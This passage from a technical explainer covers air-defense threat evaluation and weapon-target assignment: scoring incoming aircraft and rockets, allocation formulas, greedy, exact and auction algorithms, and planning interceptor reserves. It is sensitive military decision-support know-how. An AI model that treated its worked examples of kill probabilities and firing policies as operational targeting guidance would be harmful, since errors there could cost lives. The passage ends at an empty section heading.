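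$$t = -\frac{\vec r \cdot \vec v}{\|\vec v\|^2}, \qquad d = \|\vec r + \vec v\, t\|$$

A short time and a small distance both raise the score, and a negative $t$ means the aircraft is already flying away. Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009) use a similar method in *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm*. They draw a circle around each asset, extend the aircraft's course as a straight line, and calculate when the aircraft would enter the circle. Of two aircraft heading for the same asset, the one arriving sooner gets the higher value for intent.

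Because the score assumes a straight flight path, an aircraft that approaches to one side of the asset and turns toward it in the last minute has a low score until it turns. Roux and van Vuuren therefore suggest a worst-case version, which assumes that the aircraft turns toward the asset as sharply as it can and then flies there at top speed. This makes an attack harder to hide, but it also raises the scores of many aircraft that are only passing by.

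Fuzzy rules replace sharp thresholds with degrees between 0 and 1. Suppose "near" falls from 1 at 10 km to 0 at 50 km, and "fast" rises from 0 at 100 m/s to 1 at 300 m/s. A track 20 km away at 240 m/s is near to degree 0.75 and fast to degree 0.7. The rule "if near and fast, then dangerous" usually uses the smaller degree, so the track is dangerous to degree 0.7. A degree measures how well a word such as "fast" fits a known speed, so it is not a probability. Experts can write and read such rules easily, but Taşdemir and Atan (2026) point out in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* that the number of rules grows with the number of criteria. With three grades for each criterion, six criteria allow 729 combinations, and 26 criteria allow about 2.5 trillion.

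A Bayesian network works with actual probabilities. It is a diagram in which arrows connect things that nobody can observe directly, such as the pilot's intent, to things that sensors can pick up. Each arrow needs figures for how likely the evidence is in each case. Suppose 30% of aircraft of a certain kind intend to attack, and that 60% of attackers but only 10% of the others would have their fire-control radar switched on at this point. If the defender detects the radar, the chance of an attack rises to

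$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 72\%$$

If the defender's receiver is broken, the software can leave out this piece of evidence and use the rest. Johansson and Falkman (2008) chose the method in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation* because it can handle imperfect observations like these, and they tested their network on a synthetic scenario. *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier* combines the fuzzy and probabilistic approaches by deriving a fuzzy version of Bayes' theorem.

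Such networks usually estimate capability and intent separately. Capability is easier to estimate because it depends on things like the aircraft's weapons, its distance and the size of its formation. Roux and van Vuuren list clues to intent, such as heading, height, fire-control radar and attempts to avoid tracking, but they say that judging intent is often very subjective. The evidence can be spread over a long time and a large area, and there is no good model of how a particular pilot decides.

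The most ambitious level of their own design estimates the probability that an aircraft will destroy an asset. In simplified form, it is

$$P(\text{hostile}) \times P(\text{attacks, if hostile}) \times P(\text{hits, if it attacks}) \times P(\text{destroys, if it hits})$$

The software estimates the second factor by comparing the flight path with templates of known attack techniques, such as a climb followed by a dive, and working out which stage the pilot has reached. This requires detailed knowledge of the enemy's aircraft, weapons and habits, which is hard to get. Roux and van Vuuren would therefore run this model in the background, alongside the flags and scores, and have it alert the operator once it detects an attack.

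The first factor, the probability that the aircraft is hostile, makes the ranking depend on identification. If an aircraft has a 30% chance of being hostile and would then have a 0.9 probability of destroying its target, its threat value is 0.27. It ranks above an aircraft that is certainly hostile but has only a 0.2 probability of destroying its target, which gives a threat value of 0.2. That order is useful for choosing which aircraft to examine next, but not which to shoot down, because the top-ranked aircraft is probably not hostile.

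### Three tracks and two assets

Suppose a unit defends an air base and a power station 27 km to the east of it. Three tracks approach, all at 300 m/s:

- Track 1 is 18 km north of the air base and flying straight at it.
- Track 2 is 27 km west of the air base, on an easterly course that passes 4 km north of both assets.
- Track 3 is 27 km north of the power station and flying straight at it.

For each pair of track and asset, let the threat value be

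$$T = \left(1 - \frac{d}{20\text{ km}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{t}{300\text{ s}}\right)$$

and zero if either bracket is negative. Track 2 will pass the air base in 90 seconds, so its value there is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. To get one score per track, Roux and van Vuuren multiply the value for each asset by that asset's priority and add up the results. The priorities sum to 1. Planners set them before deployment according to how important, how repairable and how vulnerable each asset is.

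| Track | Value for air base | Value for power station | Score if priorities are 0.7 and 0.3 | Score if priorities are 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

With the first pair of priorities the order is 1, 2, 3, and with the second it is 3, 2, 1, although the aircraft and the radar data are the same. An operator who sees only the ranked list can't tell how much of the order comes from the radar data and how much from the priority a planner gave to power stations.

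With equal priorities, track 2 ranks first at 0.44, ahead of track 1 at 0.40 and track 3 at 0.35, although it is the only one on course to miss both assets. This happens because its score includes points for each asset it passes. Using only the highest weighted value for each track would put track 2 last, at 0.28, but would also ignore the extra danger from a bomber that could attack two assets in one flight.

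Uncertainty about a track's identity can also change the ranking. If track 3 has only a 40% chance of being hostile and the other two are definitely hostile, its score falls from 0.49 to 0.20, and it drops from first place to last.

### Checking a score that has no true value

A threat score can't be checked the way an engineer checks a predicted impact point, by finding the crater. If the defender shoots the aircraft down, nobody learns whether it would have attacked. If it turns away, the pilot may have lost courage or may never have meant any harm. If a score of 0.49 is meant as a probability, it can be tested in principle, because assets should be destroyed in about 49% of the cases with that score. But the test would require many similar attacks that nobody tried to stop.

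Expert judgment is one substitute. Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to prioritize 20 types of simultaneous target, and the answers differed widely. Averaging the answers is easy, but it doesn't show which experts were right. Roux and van Vuuren also write that a product has to confirm what operators already think if it is to sell. Software that meets this requirement will repeat the operators' mistakes, and software that ranked threats better than the operators do would not meet it.

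The other substitute is simulation. *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms* (Johansson and Falkman, 2008) proposed judging ranking methods by how well the defended assets survive. *Performance Evaluation of TEWA Systems for Improved Decision Support* (Johansson and Falkman, 2009) added the cost of the resources used, and described research on testing these systems as "close to non-existing". In its experiments, changing one part of the threat-evaluation or weapon-assignment setup could have a large effect on the whole system. A simulation therefore tests the whole chain, and a good ranking may look bad if the software that assigns the interceptors is poor.

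Simulating the three tracks can reveal a fault in the scoring method. Suppose that tracks 1 and 3 will destroy their assets unless stopped, that track 2 is only taking photographs, and that the defender has one interceptor with a kill probability of 0.8. With equal priorities, a defender who follows the added-up score fires at track 2 and loses both assets. Firing at track 1 would have saved, on average, 40% of the total value.

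The test can't show whether the priorities are right, because it uses them to measure the result. With a priority of 0.7 on the air base, firing at track 1 saves 0.56 on average and firing at track 3 saves 0.24. If the planner swaps the priorities, the two results swap as well, so either set looks right when it is used to measure its own result. The result also depends on the scenario writer's decision that track 2 carried a camera.

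Truter (2016), in *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework*, still found no generic framework for such tests in the open literature and built one for South African algorithms. The framework revealed limitations in the algorithms, and the proposed remedies included a new way of combining threat values.

### A neural network trained on earlier scores

A neural network can learn a scoring rule from examples, so an engineer doesn't have to write one, but someone still has to provide the correct score for each example. Taşdemir and Atan collected 223 targets with threat scores from the tables of 56 earlier studies and described each target by 26 criteria, which required 5,798 values. The studies contained 1,552 of these, about seven per target, and Taşdemir and Atan filled in the other 4,246 from similar targets.

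They then calculated a score of their own for each target, a weighted sum of the criteria. The listed weights match each criterion's share of all uses in the earlier studies. Distance from the air-defense system has the largest weight, 0.133, because 49 studies used it, while intent gets 0.022 because only eight did. That measures how popular a criterion is among researchers, and popularity may partly reflect how easy it is to measure. The network's task was to reproduce a blend of the old and new scores:

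$$\text{training score} = \sqrt{\text{published score} \times \text{weighted sum}}$$

On the 20% of targets kept out of training, the best version reached a correlation of 0.96 with these training scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that a small network can imitate the blend on data prepared in the same way. But the task was easier than it sounds, because the weighted sum is a simple formula applied to the same 26 numbers that the network receives as input. Taşdemir and Atan also filled gaps in the data partly by drawing on targets with similar threat scores, so the inputs already contained some information about the answers. The four listed results ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, and the test set had only about 45 targets.

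None of this shows whether the published scores were right, because a network trained on bad scores could reach the same correlation.

Even judged only as an imitation, the network is too imprecise for ranking targets. Its mean squared error is 0.0025, which means a typical error of about 0.05. In a demonstration with five targets, a bomber ranked first with a score of 0.73, and the other four scored between 0.59 and 0.64. The order of those four depends on differences smaller than the typical error. The input table also lacks all five targets' distances from the air-defense system, the criterion with the largest weight, so the software had to fill them in.

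The weighted sum also mixes the two questions that Roux and van Vuuren want to keep apart. IFF status is one of the 26 criteria, and its weight means that a change from friend to foe can move the sum by at most 0.046, about a third as much as moving the aircraft from the farthest distance to the nearest. A friendly bomber close to the battery could easily outscore a distant enemy. Another criterion raises the score when little is known about a target, so that operators don't overlook it. That is sensible for directing attention, but if the score were used to fire automatically, as Taşdemir and Atan suggest it could be, the system would be more likely to shoot at a target because information about it was missing.

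They acknowledge that they have not fully tested the network on noisy, incomplete data in real-time combat conditions, and they list a high-accuracy simulation as future work. A useful test would run the network and the plain weighted sum through the same simulated attacks and compare how many assets survive with each.

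## Assigning interceptors to threats

After ranking the threats, the software still has to determine how many interceptors to fire at each one and which launchers should fire them. The simplest approach is to go down the list and give each threat the best interceptor still available. *A Survey on Weapon Target Allocation Models and Applications* calls this the threat-by-threat perspective and contrasts it with planning for all the threats together. Planning for them together requires a formula that gives every possible plan a single score.

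### The static problem

The standard formula goes back to a 1958 paper by Alan Manne. It describes a single salvo in which the defender knows every threat and every available interceptor beforehand. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, write it as

$$\min \sum_{j=1}^{n} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{ij} \le W_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

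- $j$ numbers the threats from 1 to $n$, and $i$ numbers the types of interceptor from 1 to $m$.
- $V_j$ is the value of threat $j$, meaning the loss to expect if it gets through.
- $p_{ij}$ is the kill probability of one interceptor of type $i$ against threat $j$.
- $W_i$ is the stock of type $i$.
- $x_{ij}$ is the number of interceptors of type $i$ to fire at threat $j$. It must be a whole number, zero or more, and it is the only quantity the software can choose.

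The factor $(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$ is the chance that all the interceptors of type $i$ fired at threat $j$ miss. The product over all types is the chance that the threat survives, and multiplying it by $V_j$ gives the expected loss from that threat. The sum over all threats is the leakage, measured in value. If a threat worth 10 is assigned two interceptors with a kill probability of 0.8 and one with a kill probability of 0.5, the expected loss is 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

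The value given to each threat must measure how bad it is relative to the others, so scores that only rank the threats are not enough. A threat worth 10 must be twice as bad as a threat worth 5, because the software will let two of the smaller threats through to stop the larger one.

This formula gives no value to unused interceptors, and each extra shot lowers the expected loss a little, so the best plan fires every interceptor that has any chance of a hit. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) adds the cost of each interceptor to the sum, which extends the fire-or-ignore rule to many threats at once. It also allows a minimum kill probability for threats that must not get through. If each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8, a 99% requirement means firing three at that threat, whatever the effect on the rest of the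 plan. Planning over several rounds, where the defender sees the result of one salvo before firing the next, builds on the same formula.

### Destroying threats or saving assets

Another version counts the value of the assets that survive. In slightly adapted notation, Asadi Ghanbari and colleagues give it as

$$\max \sum_{a} \omega_a \prod_{j \in G_a} \Big(1 - \pi_{ja} \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}\Big)$$

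Here $\omega_a$ is the value of asset $a$, $G_a$ is the set of threats aimed at it, and $\pi_{ja}$ is the chance that threat $j$ destroys the asset if no interceptor stops the threat. The formula uses the outer product because the asset survives only if every threat in $G_a$ fails.

The two versions can produce opposite plans. Suppose three missiles are headed for a town worth 10 and one for a power station worth 6. Any missile that gets through destroys its target, and the defender has two interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8. In the threat version, each missile headed for the town has a value of 10, so the best plan is to fire one interceptor at each of two of them. The town is still destroyed by the third missile, and the power station is undefended and destroyed too. In the asset version, the best plan is to fire both interceptors at the missile headed for the power station,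 which then has a 96% chance of surviving.

Asadi Ghanbari and colleagues call this a preferential defense, because the defender gives up some assets to save others. Which assets the defender should protect can change abruptly with the number of interceptors. With four interceptors instead of two, the best plan fires one at each missile, so the town gets three interceptors instead of none. This plan saves an average value of 10 × 0.8³ + 6 × 0.8 ≈ 9.9.

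The asset version requires knowing which threat is headed for which asset. The survey therefore recommends it for defense against ballistic missiles, artillery and mortars, and recommends the threat version when the defender isn't sure where the threats are going. Most work on solving the problem quickly uses the threat version or a close variant of it.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

In 1986, Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that no known method solves every case exactly in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

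Checking every possible plan is practical only for small attacks. If each of 10 different interceptors can go to any of 10 threats, there are 10 billion plans, and a computer that checks a billion a second would need 10 seconds. With 20 interceptors and 20 threats, there are about 10²⁶ plans, and the same computer would need more than 3 billion years.

The proof covers the worst case, but many cases are much easier. If no threat gets more than one interceptor, the product in the formula has only one factor, and the problem becomes an ordinary assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs. Fast exact methods for such problems have existed for decades. When there are far more threats than interceptors, a second shot at the same threat is almost never the best use of an interceptor, so the problem tends to take this easier form. Ahuja and colleagues solved a case with 80 interceptors and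 160 threats exactly in 0.06 seconds. With 80 interceptors and 80 threats, their best exact method took 16 hours, almost a million times as long.

### The greedy method

The greedy method assigns one interceptor at a time. At each step, it picks the interceptor-threat pair that lowers the expected loss most, adds it to the plan, and recalculates. Ahuja and colleagues used a version of this method to calculate bounds for problems with up to 40 interceptors and 80 threats in less than a thousandth of a second.

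If all the interceptors are alike, the result is the best possible plan. "Alike" means that they all have the same kill probability against any given threat, although one threat may be harder to hit than another. The following table shows how much each successive interceptor lowers the expected loss when the kill probability is always 0.8:

| Threat value | First interceptor | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
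| 10 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

With four interceptors, the greedy method takes the four largest reductions in the table, 8.0, 4.8, 2.4 and 1.6, so no other plan can lower the loss further. The method can always reach the largest reductions because those in each row get smaller from left to right. If each interceptor also had a cost of 1, the method would stop after the fourth, because the fifth would lower the loss by only 0.96.

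In the asset version, the values in a row don't always fall, so the greedy method can fail even with identical interceptors. Suppose four interceptors must defend the town and the power station. The first shot at a missile headed for the town saves nothing, because the other two missiles headed there still hit. The greedy method therefore assigns all four interceptors to the missile headed for the power station and saves 6.0 on average, while the best assignment saves 9.9.

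When the interceptors differ, it can fail in the threat version too. Suppose there are two threats with values 10 and 9. Interceptor A has a kill probability of 0.9 against the first and 0.8 against the second, and interceptor B has 0.8 and 0.1. The largest single reduction comes from firing A at the first threat, which lowers the expected loss by 9. B could then lower it by 0.8 at the first threat or by 0.9 at the second, so B goes to the second. There are only four plans that use both interceptors:

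| Plan | Loss from first threat | Loss from second threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at first, B at second (greedy) | 1.0 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| B at first, A at second | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Both at first | 0.2 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Both at second | 10.0 | 1.6 | 11.6 |

The greedy plan leaves more than twice the expected loss of the best plan. It does slightly better against the first threat but uses up the only interceptor that works against the second. A real battery could face this choice if B were a short-range missile that could barely reach the second threat. Going down the ranked list and giving each threat the best remaining interceptor produces the same bad plan.

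### Exact methods

Most exact methods are forms of branch and bound, which divides the plans into groups and discards a group once it is clear that none of its plans can be the best. In the example above, suppose the software has already found the plan with a loss of 3.8 and next considers the plans that fire A at the first threat. It can calculate a lower bound on their loss as if B could be fired at both threats at once, which gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.3. Every real plan in the group has a loss of at least 8.3, which is more than 3.8, so the software can discard the whole group.

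The closer the bounds are to the true values, the more groups the software can discard. Ahuja and colleagues get their closest bounds with a method that Manne credited to George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming. It uses logarithms, so that the effects of several interceptors on one threat add up instead of multiplying:

$$y_j = \sum_{i} x_{ij}\,\big(-\ln(1-p_{ij})\big), \qquad \text{chance that threat } j \text{ survives} = e^{-y_j}$$

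An interceptor with a kill probability of 0.8 adds 1.61 to $y_j$, and one with 0.9 adds 2.30. Together they add 3.91, and $e^{-3.91}$ is 0.02, which equals 0.2 × 0.1, the probability that the threat survives both. The only nonlinear term left in the problem is $e^{-y_j}$, which the software can approximate with short straight lines. Standard solvers for linear problems with whole-number variables can then compute the assignment.

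Lines that touch the curve from below underestimate the loss, and lines that join points on the curve overestimate it. Norkin uses both, so the true value lies between the two estimates. With points at $y$ = 1 and $y$ = 2, the estimates of a threat's chance of surviving a single interceptor with a kill probability of 0.8 are 0.188 and 0.226, while the true chance is 0.2. More points bring the two estimates closer together but make the problem larger.

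*Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* (Kline, 2018) reports that a commercial solver using the original formula wrongly labeled a plan optimal about 21% of the time, and that the logarithmic version was more reliable. Engineers should therefore test a solver on cases with a known answer before trusting it to identify optimal plans.

Newer exact methods use branch-and-price. The software treats a whole set of interceptors for one threat, such as "numbers 3 and 7 at threat 5", as a single option. It can calculate each option's expected loss beforehand, which removes the awkward product. It then only has to pick one option per threat without using any interceptor twice. The difficulty is the number of options, about 10²⁴ per threat with 80 interceptors. The usual remedy, which *On Branch-and-Price for Project Scheduling* (2025) describes for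 a different problem, is to start with a few options, solve the problem with those, and then search for a new option that would improve the result. The software repeats this until no such option exists. If the solution contains fractions of options, the software branches and continues.

Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2007) made an early application of branch-and-price to a related problem in *A branch-and-price algorithm for a targeting problem*. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) add constraints that rule out many fractional results. They report exact solutions in seconds for problems that used to take hours, and say the method can handle 10,000 interceptors and 10,000 threats on a laptop. That is far more than any battery has to assign, so the static textbook problem no longer needs a faster exact method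 for most practical purposes.

In *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Shin, Lee and Choi (2019) added the realistic constraint that interceptors can get in each other's way. Two may collide, or one may detect the other with its sensor and chase it instead of the threat. In their simulation, an interceptor could chase another that was within 2 km and 8 degrees of its sensor's line of flight. They simulated two launchers 500 m apart, divided each threat's path into 30 possible interception points, and checked every pair of shots from the two launchers in advance. With six threats, half of the pairs interfered.

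Without this constraint, the solver needed 0.1 seconds for six threats and 2.4 seconds for twelve. With it, the solver needed 3 hours for six and more than 8 hours for twelve. It found good plans in less than 100 seconds for six and 15 minutes for twelve, then spent the rest of the time trying to prove that no better plan existed. Even 100 seconds is most of the Grad's two-minute flight. Leaving out the constraint is also unsafe. For six threats, the plan made without it used ten interceptors and the plan made with it used eight, because some of the ten might have interfered with each other.

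### Fast approximate methods

A defender needs a good plan in time, even if it can't be proved to be the best. Kline calls a method "real-time" if it finishes within the missile's flight time from launch to impact. This definition is generous because only part of the flight is left for a decision, perhaps as little as half a second near Gaza.

Ahuja and colleagues first build a plan by solving a series of simpler problems, and then improve it by exchanging interceptors between threats. An exchange can involve two threats, three, or up to eight in a ring. In the example with values 10 and 9, a single exchange of A and B turns the greedy plan into the best one. Their results show how the methods compare:

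| Method | Interceptors | Threats | Run time | Gap from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with linear approximation | 20 | 20 | 6.6 s | none |
| Exact, with linear approximation | 40 | 40 | 51 s | none |
| Exact, with linear approximation | 80 | 80 | 16 hours | none |
| First plan only | 80 | 20 | 0.11 s | 2.3% |
| First plan plus exchanges | 80 | 20 | 0.16 s | none |
| First plan plus exchanges | 80 | 80 | 0.16 s | 0.0003% |
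| First plan plus exchanges | 200 | 200 | 1.1 s | 0.0008% |

In tests with 80 interceptors and 80 threats, the approximate method was several hundred thousand times as fast as the exact one, and its assignments were practically as good. The tests ran on a desktop computer from 2003, and a current one would be faster.

The test data may have made this too easy. Real data are classified, so Ahuja and colleagues drew random values between 25 and 100 and random kill probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. With these numbers, every interceptor is fairly good against every threat, so a wrong choice does little harm. The greedy method failed so badly in the earlier example because B had a kill probability of only 0.1 against one threat. A real defense has many pairs of interceptors and threats with such low kill probabilities, since an interceptor that can't reach a threat has a kill probability of zero.

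Evolutionary methods are a popular alternative. A genetic algorithm scores a set of random plans with the formula, combines assignments from the better ones, makes a few random changes, and repeats the process. Simulated annealing changes a single plan at random and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Tabu search temporarily forbids undoing recent changes. Tokgöz and Bulkan (2013), in *Weapon Target Assignment with Combinatorial Optimization Techniques*, applied all three to large cases and compared the results with solutions from optimization software.

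An evolutionary method can be stopped at any moment and still produce a plan, which is useful under a deadline. But the plan comes without a bound, so the operator can't tell whether it is 1% or 50% worse than the best one. Ahuja and colleagues point out that nobody could say how good the earlier approximate methods were until there were exact methods for moderately large cases.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to make the assignments. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports better results than selected exact and approximate methods. An exact method finds an optimal plan if it finishes, so any advantage over it must come from speed or from a time limit that stops the exact method early.

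Ordinary software may be enough to support an operator facing a moderate number of threats. *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats* describes a ship-defense aid that runs on a general-purpose laptop and could continuously recommend pairings of weapons and threats in real time.

### Assignment without a central computer

All these methods assume that one computer has all the data. If an enemy destroys that computer or jams its links, the launchers have to agree on a plan among themselves. They should do this with as few radio messages as possible, because the messages reveal the launchers' positions.

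Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, propose a kind of auction. Each unit knows the threats it can observe, their values and its own interceptors, and it keeps a copy of the current plan. An auction round has three steps:

1. Each unit calculates how much each of its interceptors could lower the total of expected loss and interceptor costs, and lists the useful assignments as bids.
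2. The units send their lists to one another, if necessary through other units.
3. Each unit merges all the lists and accepts the best bid. It then deletes every other bid that uses the same interceptor or affects the same threat, accepts the best remaining bid, and continues until the list is empty.

All units have the same bids and follow the same rule, so they arrive at the same plan without a commander. The deletions keep the calculations valid, because the benefit of a second interceptor depends on what is already going to that threat, and the old figure is wrong once the plan changes. Bids for different threats don't affect each other and their benefits add up, so a unit can accept many bids in one round.

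In 100 random cases with up to 30 threats and 15 units, this method had a lower total after one round than two older methods. One of these, CBAA, was at a disadvantage because it allows only one interceptor per threat, as Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge. In a better test, they compared the method with the true optimum in 100 cases with two to five threats and at most nine interceptors. The typical result was almost identical to the optimum after one or two rounds. However, these cases are very small, and the method could have failed badly in some of them without changing the typical result.

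With the two threats worth 10 and 9, the auction can end before it finds the best plan. Suppose that A and B belong to different units and that firing them carries no penalty. The best bid is A at the first threat, which deletes B's bid for that threat, so B goes to the second. This plan has an expected loss of 9.1. In the next round, moving A alone would raise the loss to 11.6 and moving B alone would raise it to 9.2, so neither unit bids and the auction ends. Only swapping the two interceptors would lower the loss, but the method considers one move at a time.

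The method also depends more on communication than its purpose suggests. A unit can't merge the lists until it has received one from every other unit. If an attack destroys a launcher mid-round, the others wait indefinitely for its list. A time limit would end the wait, but units that had received different lists could then adopt different plans, leaving two units firing at one threat and none at another. The tests count rounds of communication and assume that every message arrives.

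Mammadov and colleagues mention another auction method, designed for air combat, that guarantees at least 50% of the best possible performance. If performance means the value of the threats destroyed, this guarantee is weak for a defender. When the best plan would destroy 95% of the threat value, a plan that destroys 47.5% meets the guarantee but lets through 52.5% instead of 5%.

### What the word "optimal" leaves out

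A plan is optimal only for the values and kill probabilities that people supply. Errors in those numbers can easily matter more than the differences between solvers. If the supplied kill probability is 0.9 and the real one is 0.8, the expected loss from a threat assigned one interceptor is twice as large as predicted. The approximate method's gap of 0.0008% is negligible in comparison. The dispute over Iron Dome's success rate shows how hard it is to determine a kill probability, even for a system with thousands of interceptions.

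A wrong kill probability can also lead to the wrong plan. The plan with a loss of 3.8 relies on interceptor B to stop the first threat with a probability of 0.8. If the enemy has added a decoy that lowers the real probability below 0.27, the greedy plan is better, but a solver using the old figure will still recommend the plan that relies on B.

Like the leakage calculation for two layers, the formula assumes that misses are independent. If they are, three interceptors with a kill probability of 0.8 each should let a threat through 0.8% of the time. But suppose 10% of threats carry a device that always defeats this type of interceptor, and the kill probability against the rest is 0.89. The average is still 0.8, so test results could look the same, but about 10% of threats will get past all three interceptors. Firing more of the same type would hardly help.

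Planners choose the values, and a modest change can leave people undefended. If planners raise the first threat's value from 10 to 50 because it is headed for a hospital, the best plan is to fire both A and B at it and let the second threat through. The best plan changes at a value of 40. Norkin also describes another objective, maximizing the chance of stopping every threat. Under that objective, whatever value planners give the first threat, the best plan is to fire B at the first threat and A at the second, which has a 64% chance of stopping both. Each plan is optimal for its own objective, and a solver can't determine which objective is right.

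## Deciding when to fire and what to hold back

The static formula covers a single known salvo, so its best plan fires every interceptor that could help. Real attacks often come in waves, and an interceptor fired at the first wave is unavailable for the next. Kline distinguishes two forms of this dynamic problem. In shoot-look-shoot, the defender fires, sees which threats survived, and may fire at them again. In the two-stage problem, a second salvo follows the first, and the defender knows in advance only the probability of each possible size of the second salvo.

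### What an interceptor is worth later

Planners describe the situation at any moment by its state, which consists of the interceptors left of each type and the threats now in the air. The decision is how many interceptors to fire at each threat. If $L_t(s)$ is the lowest expected loss from time $t$ onward in state $s$, then

$$L_t(s) = \min_a \Big[\, \ell(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[L_{t+1}(s')\big] \Big]$$

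Here $a$ is the decision, and $\ell(s,a)$ is the expected loss from threats that get through before the next decision. The next state, $s'$, is uncertain because interceptors can miss and new threats can appear.

Suppose a battery has four interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8, and faces two threats, each worth 10. There is a 50% chance that two more threats of the same kind will follow before any resupply.

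| Fired now | Held back | Loss from first salvo | Expected loss from second salvo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 13.2 |

The static formula would fire all four, but the best plan is to fire two and keep two.

If the chance of a second salvo were only 10%, firing all four would be best. The break-even point is 20%, and it follows from a simple comparison. A second shot at a threat of value $V$ helps only if the first one misses, so it saves $(1-k)kV$ on average. The same interceptor, kept for a later threat that would otherwise meet no interceptor at all, saves $kV$ if that threat comes. With a probability $q$ that it comes, keeping the interceptor is better when

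$$q > 1-k$$

A more reliable interceptor therefore gives the defender more reason to hold back the second shot.

This also lets a commander calculate $c$, the worth of an interceptor in the fire-or-ignore rule, instead of guessing it. It is the increase in expected future loss from having one fewer interceptor in stock. In the example, losing one of the two reserved interceptors raises that loss by 4. Someone still has to supply the 50% used in the calculation.

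### Estimating the reserve by simulation

An exact method works backward, finding the best use of every possible leftover stock against every possible second salvo before choosing what to fire at the first. Kline ran this on a case with eight interceptors of three types, four threats in the first salvo and two to four in the second, and the computer had not finished after four weeks.

Approximate dynamic programming replaces the exact values with estimates. Kline's version, which uses an algorithm called CAVE, repeats three steps:

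1. It divides the interceptors between the first salvo and the reserve, using its current estimate of what each reserved interceptor is worth.
2. It draws a random second salvo and calculates how the result would change with one more or one fewer interceptor of each type in reserve.
3. It moves the estimate part of the way toward those results, in smaller and smaller steps.

Once the estimates stabilize, the software treats the second salvo as one extra target. It then assigns each interceptor to a real threat or holds it in reserve, whichever is worth more.

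Kline compared the algorithm with the exact optimum in 330 small random cases, and its plans averaged about 93% of optimal. A crude rule, which fires one interceptor at each threat and keeps the rest, averaged about 88%. It took about a millisecond or less, against 5 to 11 seconds for the algorithm. The rule's main weakness is that about one in eight of its plans fell below 80% of optimal, whereas only one of the algorithm's plans did.

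In larger cases, where no one could calculate the optimum, the algorithm's gain over the crude rule was greatest when interceptors were scarce. With 16 interceptors against 14 threats now and 14 to 18 later, the crude rule uses 14 immediately and leaves two for the later threats. The algorithm did 18.5% better. With roughly one interceptor for every threat, there was sometimes no gain.

The larger cases took between 10 and 101 seconds, which is too slow for a rocket fired from nearby. More importantly, the algorithm was trained on second salvos drawn from the same distribution as those in the test, and a wartime planner has to guess that distribution. In 20 simulated attacks on ships in Arslan's *Weapon-Target Assignment for Air Defense of Naval Forces* (2024), knowing every threat from the start lowered the average chance of a hit, weighted by the value of the threats, only from 0.254 to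 0.249. But in one attack by five missiles on four ships, it lowered that chance from 0.178 to 0.133.

### Two at once, or one and then a look

If each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8 and a defender fires two at once at every threat, 4% of threats get through (0.2 × 0.2). Firing one, looking, and firing another only at the survivors, known as shoot-look-shoot, also lets 4% through. Against 20 threats, it uses an average of 24 interceptors, while firing in pairs uses 40.

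The 24 is an average, because the number of misses varies. A battery that wants a second shot for every miss in 99% of such attacks needs 28 interceptors. It could instead fire one at each threat and then two at each survivor, which uses an average of 28 and leaves 0.8% leakage, a fifth of the leakage from firing 40 in pairs. Arslan notes that navies typically fire two at the last opportunity, when they can't look again.

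Looking takes time. If the second interceptor must meet the threat at a distance $d_2$ from the town, the first has to meet it no closer than

$$d_1 = d_2\left(1+\frac{v_r}{v_i}\right) + v_r\,(t_{\text{look}} + t_{\text{react}})$$

With a six-second reaction, an assumed five seconds to judge the result, and a last interception point 2 km out, the short-range interceptor from the earlier example must first meet the Grad at least 6.5 km away to leave time for a second shot. That is feasible for the rocket fired from 40 km, but not for the town nearest Gaza, where half a second was left to decide on one shot. For a ballistic missile arriving at 2,000 m/s, the distance would rise to 29 km, beyond the reach of any short-range missile. The defender then has to fire two interceptors at once or leave the second shot to another layer.

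Arslan tested this trade-off in 30 simulated naval attacks by letting ships fire up to two interceptors at a missile at once. On average, the weighted chance of a missile hitting a ship fell from 0.256 to 0.206, and the ammunition left at the end fell from 48% to 33%. The two policies gave equal results in the arithmetic above but not here, probably because the ships often had no time for a second round. Permission to fire in pairs sometimes made a hit more likely. In one attack by three missiles on a single ship, it raised the chance of a hit from 0.41 to 0.50, and the ship ran out of ammunition under either policy. The measure doesn't count leftover ammunition, so it favors firing in pairs more than a captain expecting another attack should.

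### Dividing the work between layers

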